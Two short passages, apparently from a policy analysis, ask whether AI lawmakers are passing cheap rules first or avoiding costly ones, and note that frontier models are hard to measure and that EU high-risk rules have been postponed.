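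For frontier models, nobody can yet tell whether cost or the difficulty of measurement explains where the rules fall, because the most capable models are both expensive to restrict and hard to test. A reliable test that officials could run themselves would help, because if lawmakers still refused to set a limit, they could no longer blame measurement. The effect of existing law will remain unclear until someone scores it alongside the AI rules.

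It is too early to tell whether lawmakers are passing cheap rules first or avoiding expensive ones altogether. If the technical standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU still postpones its high-risk rules again, it will be much harder to argue that the expensive rules were just coming later.
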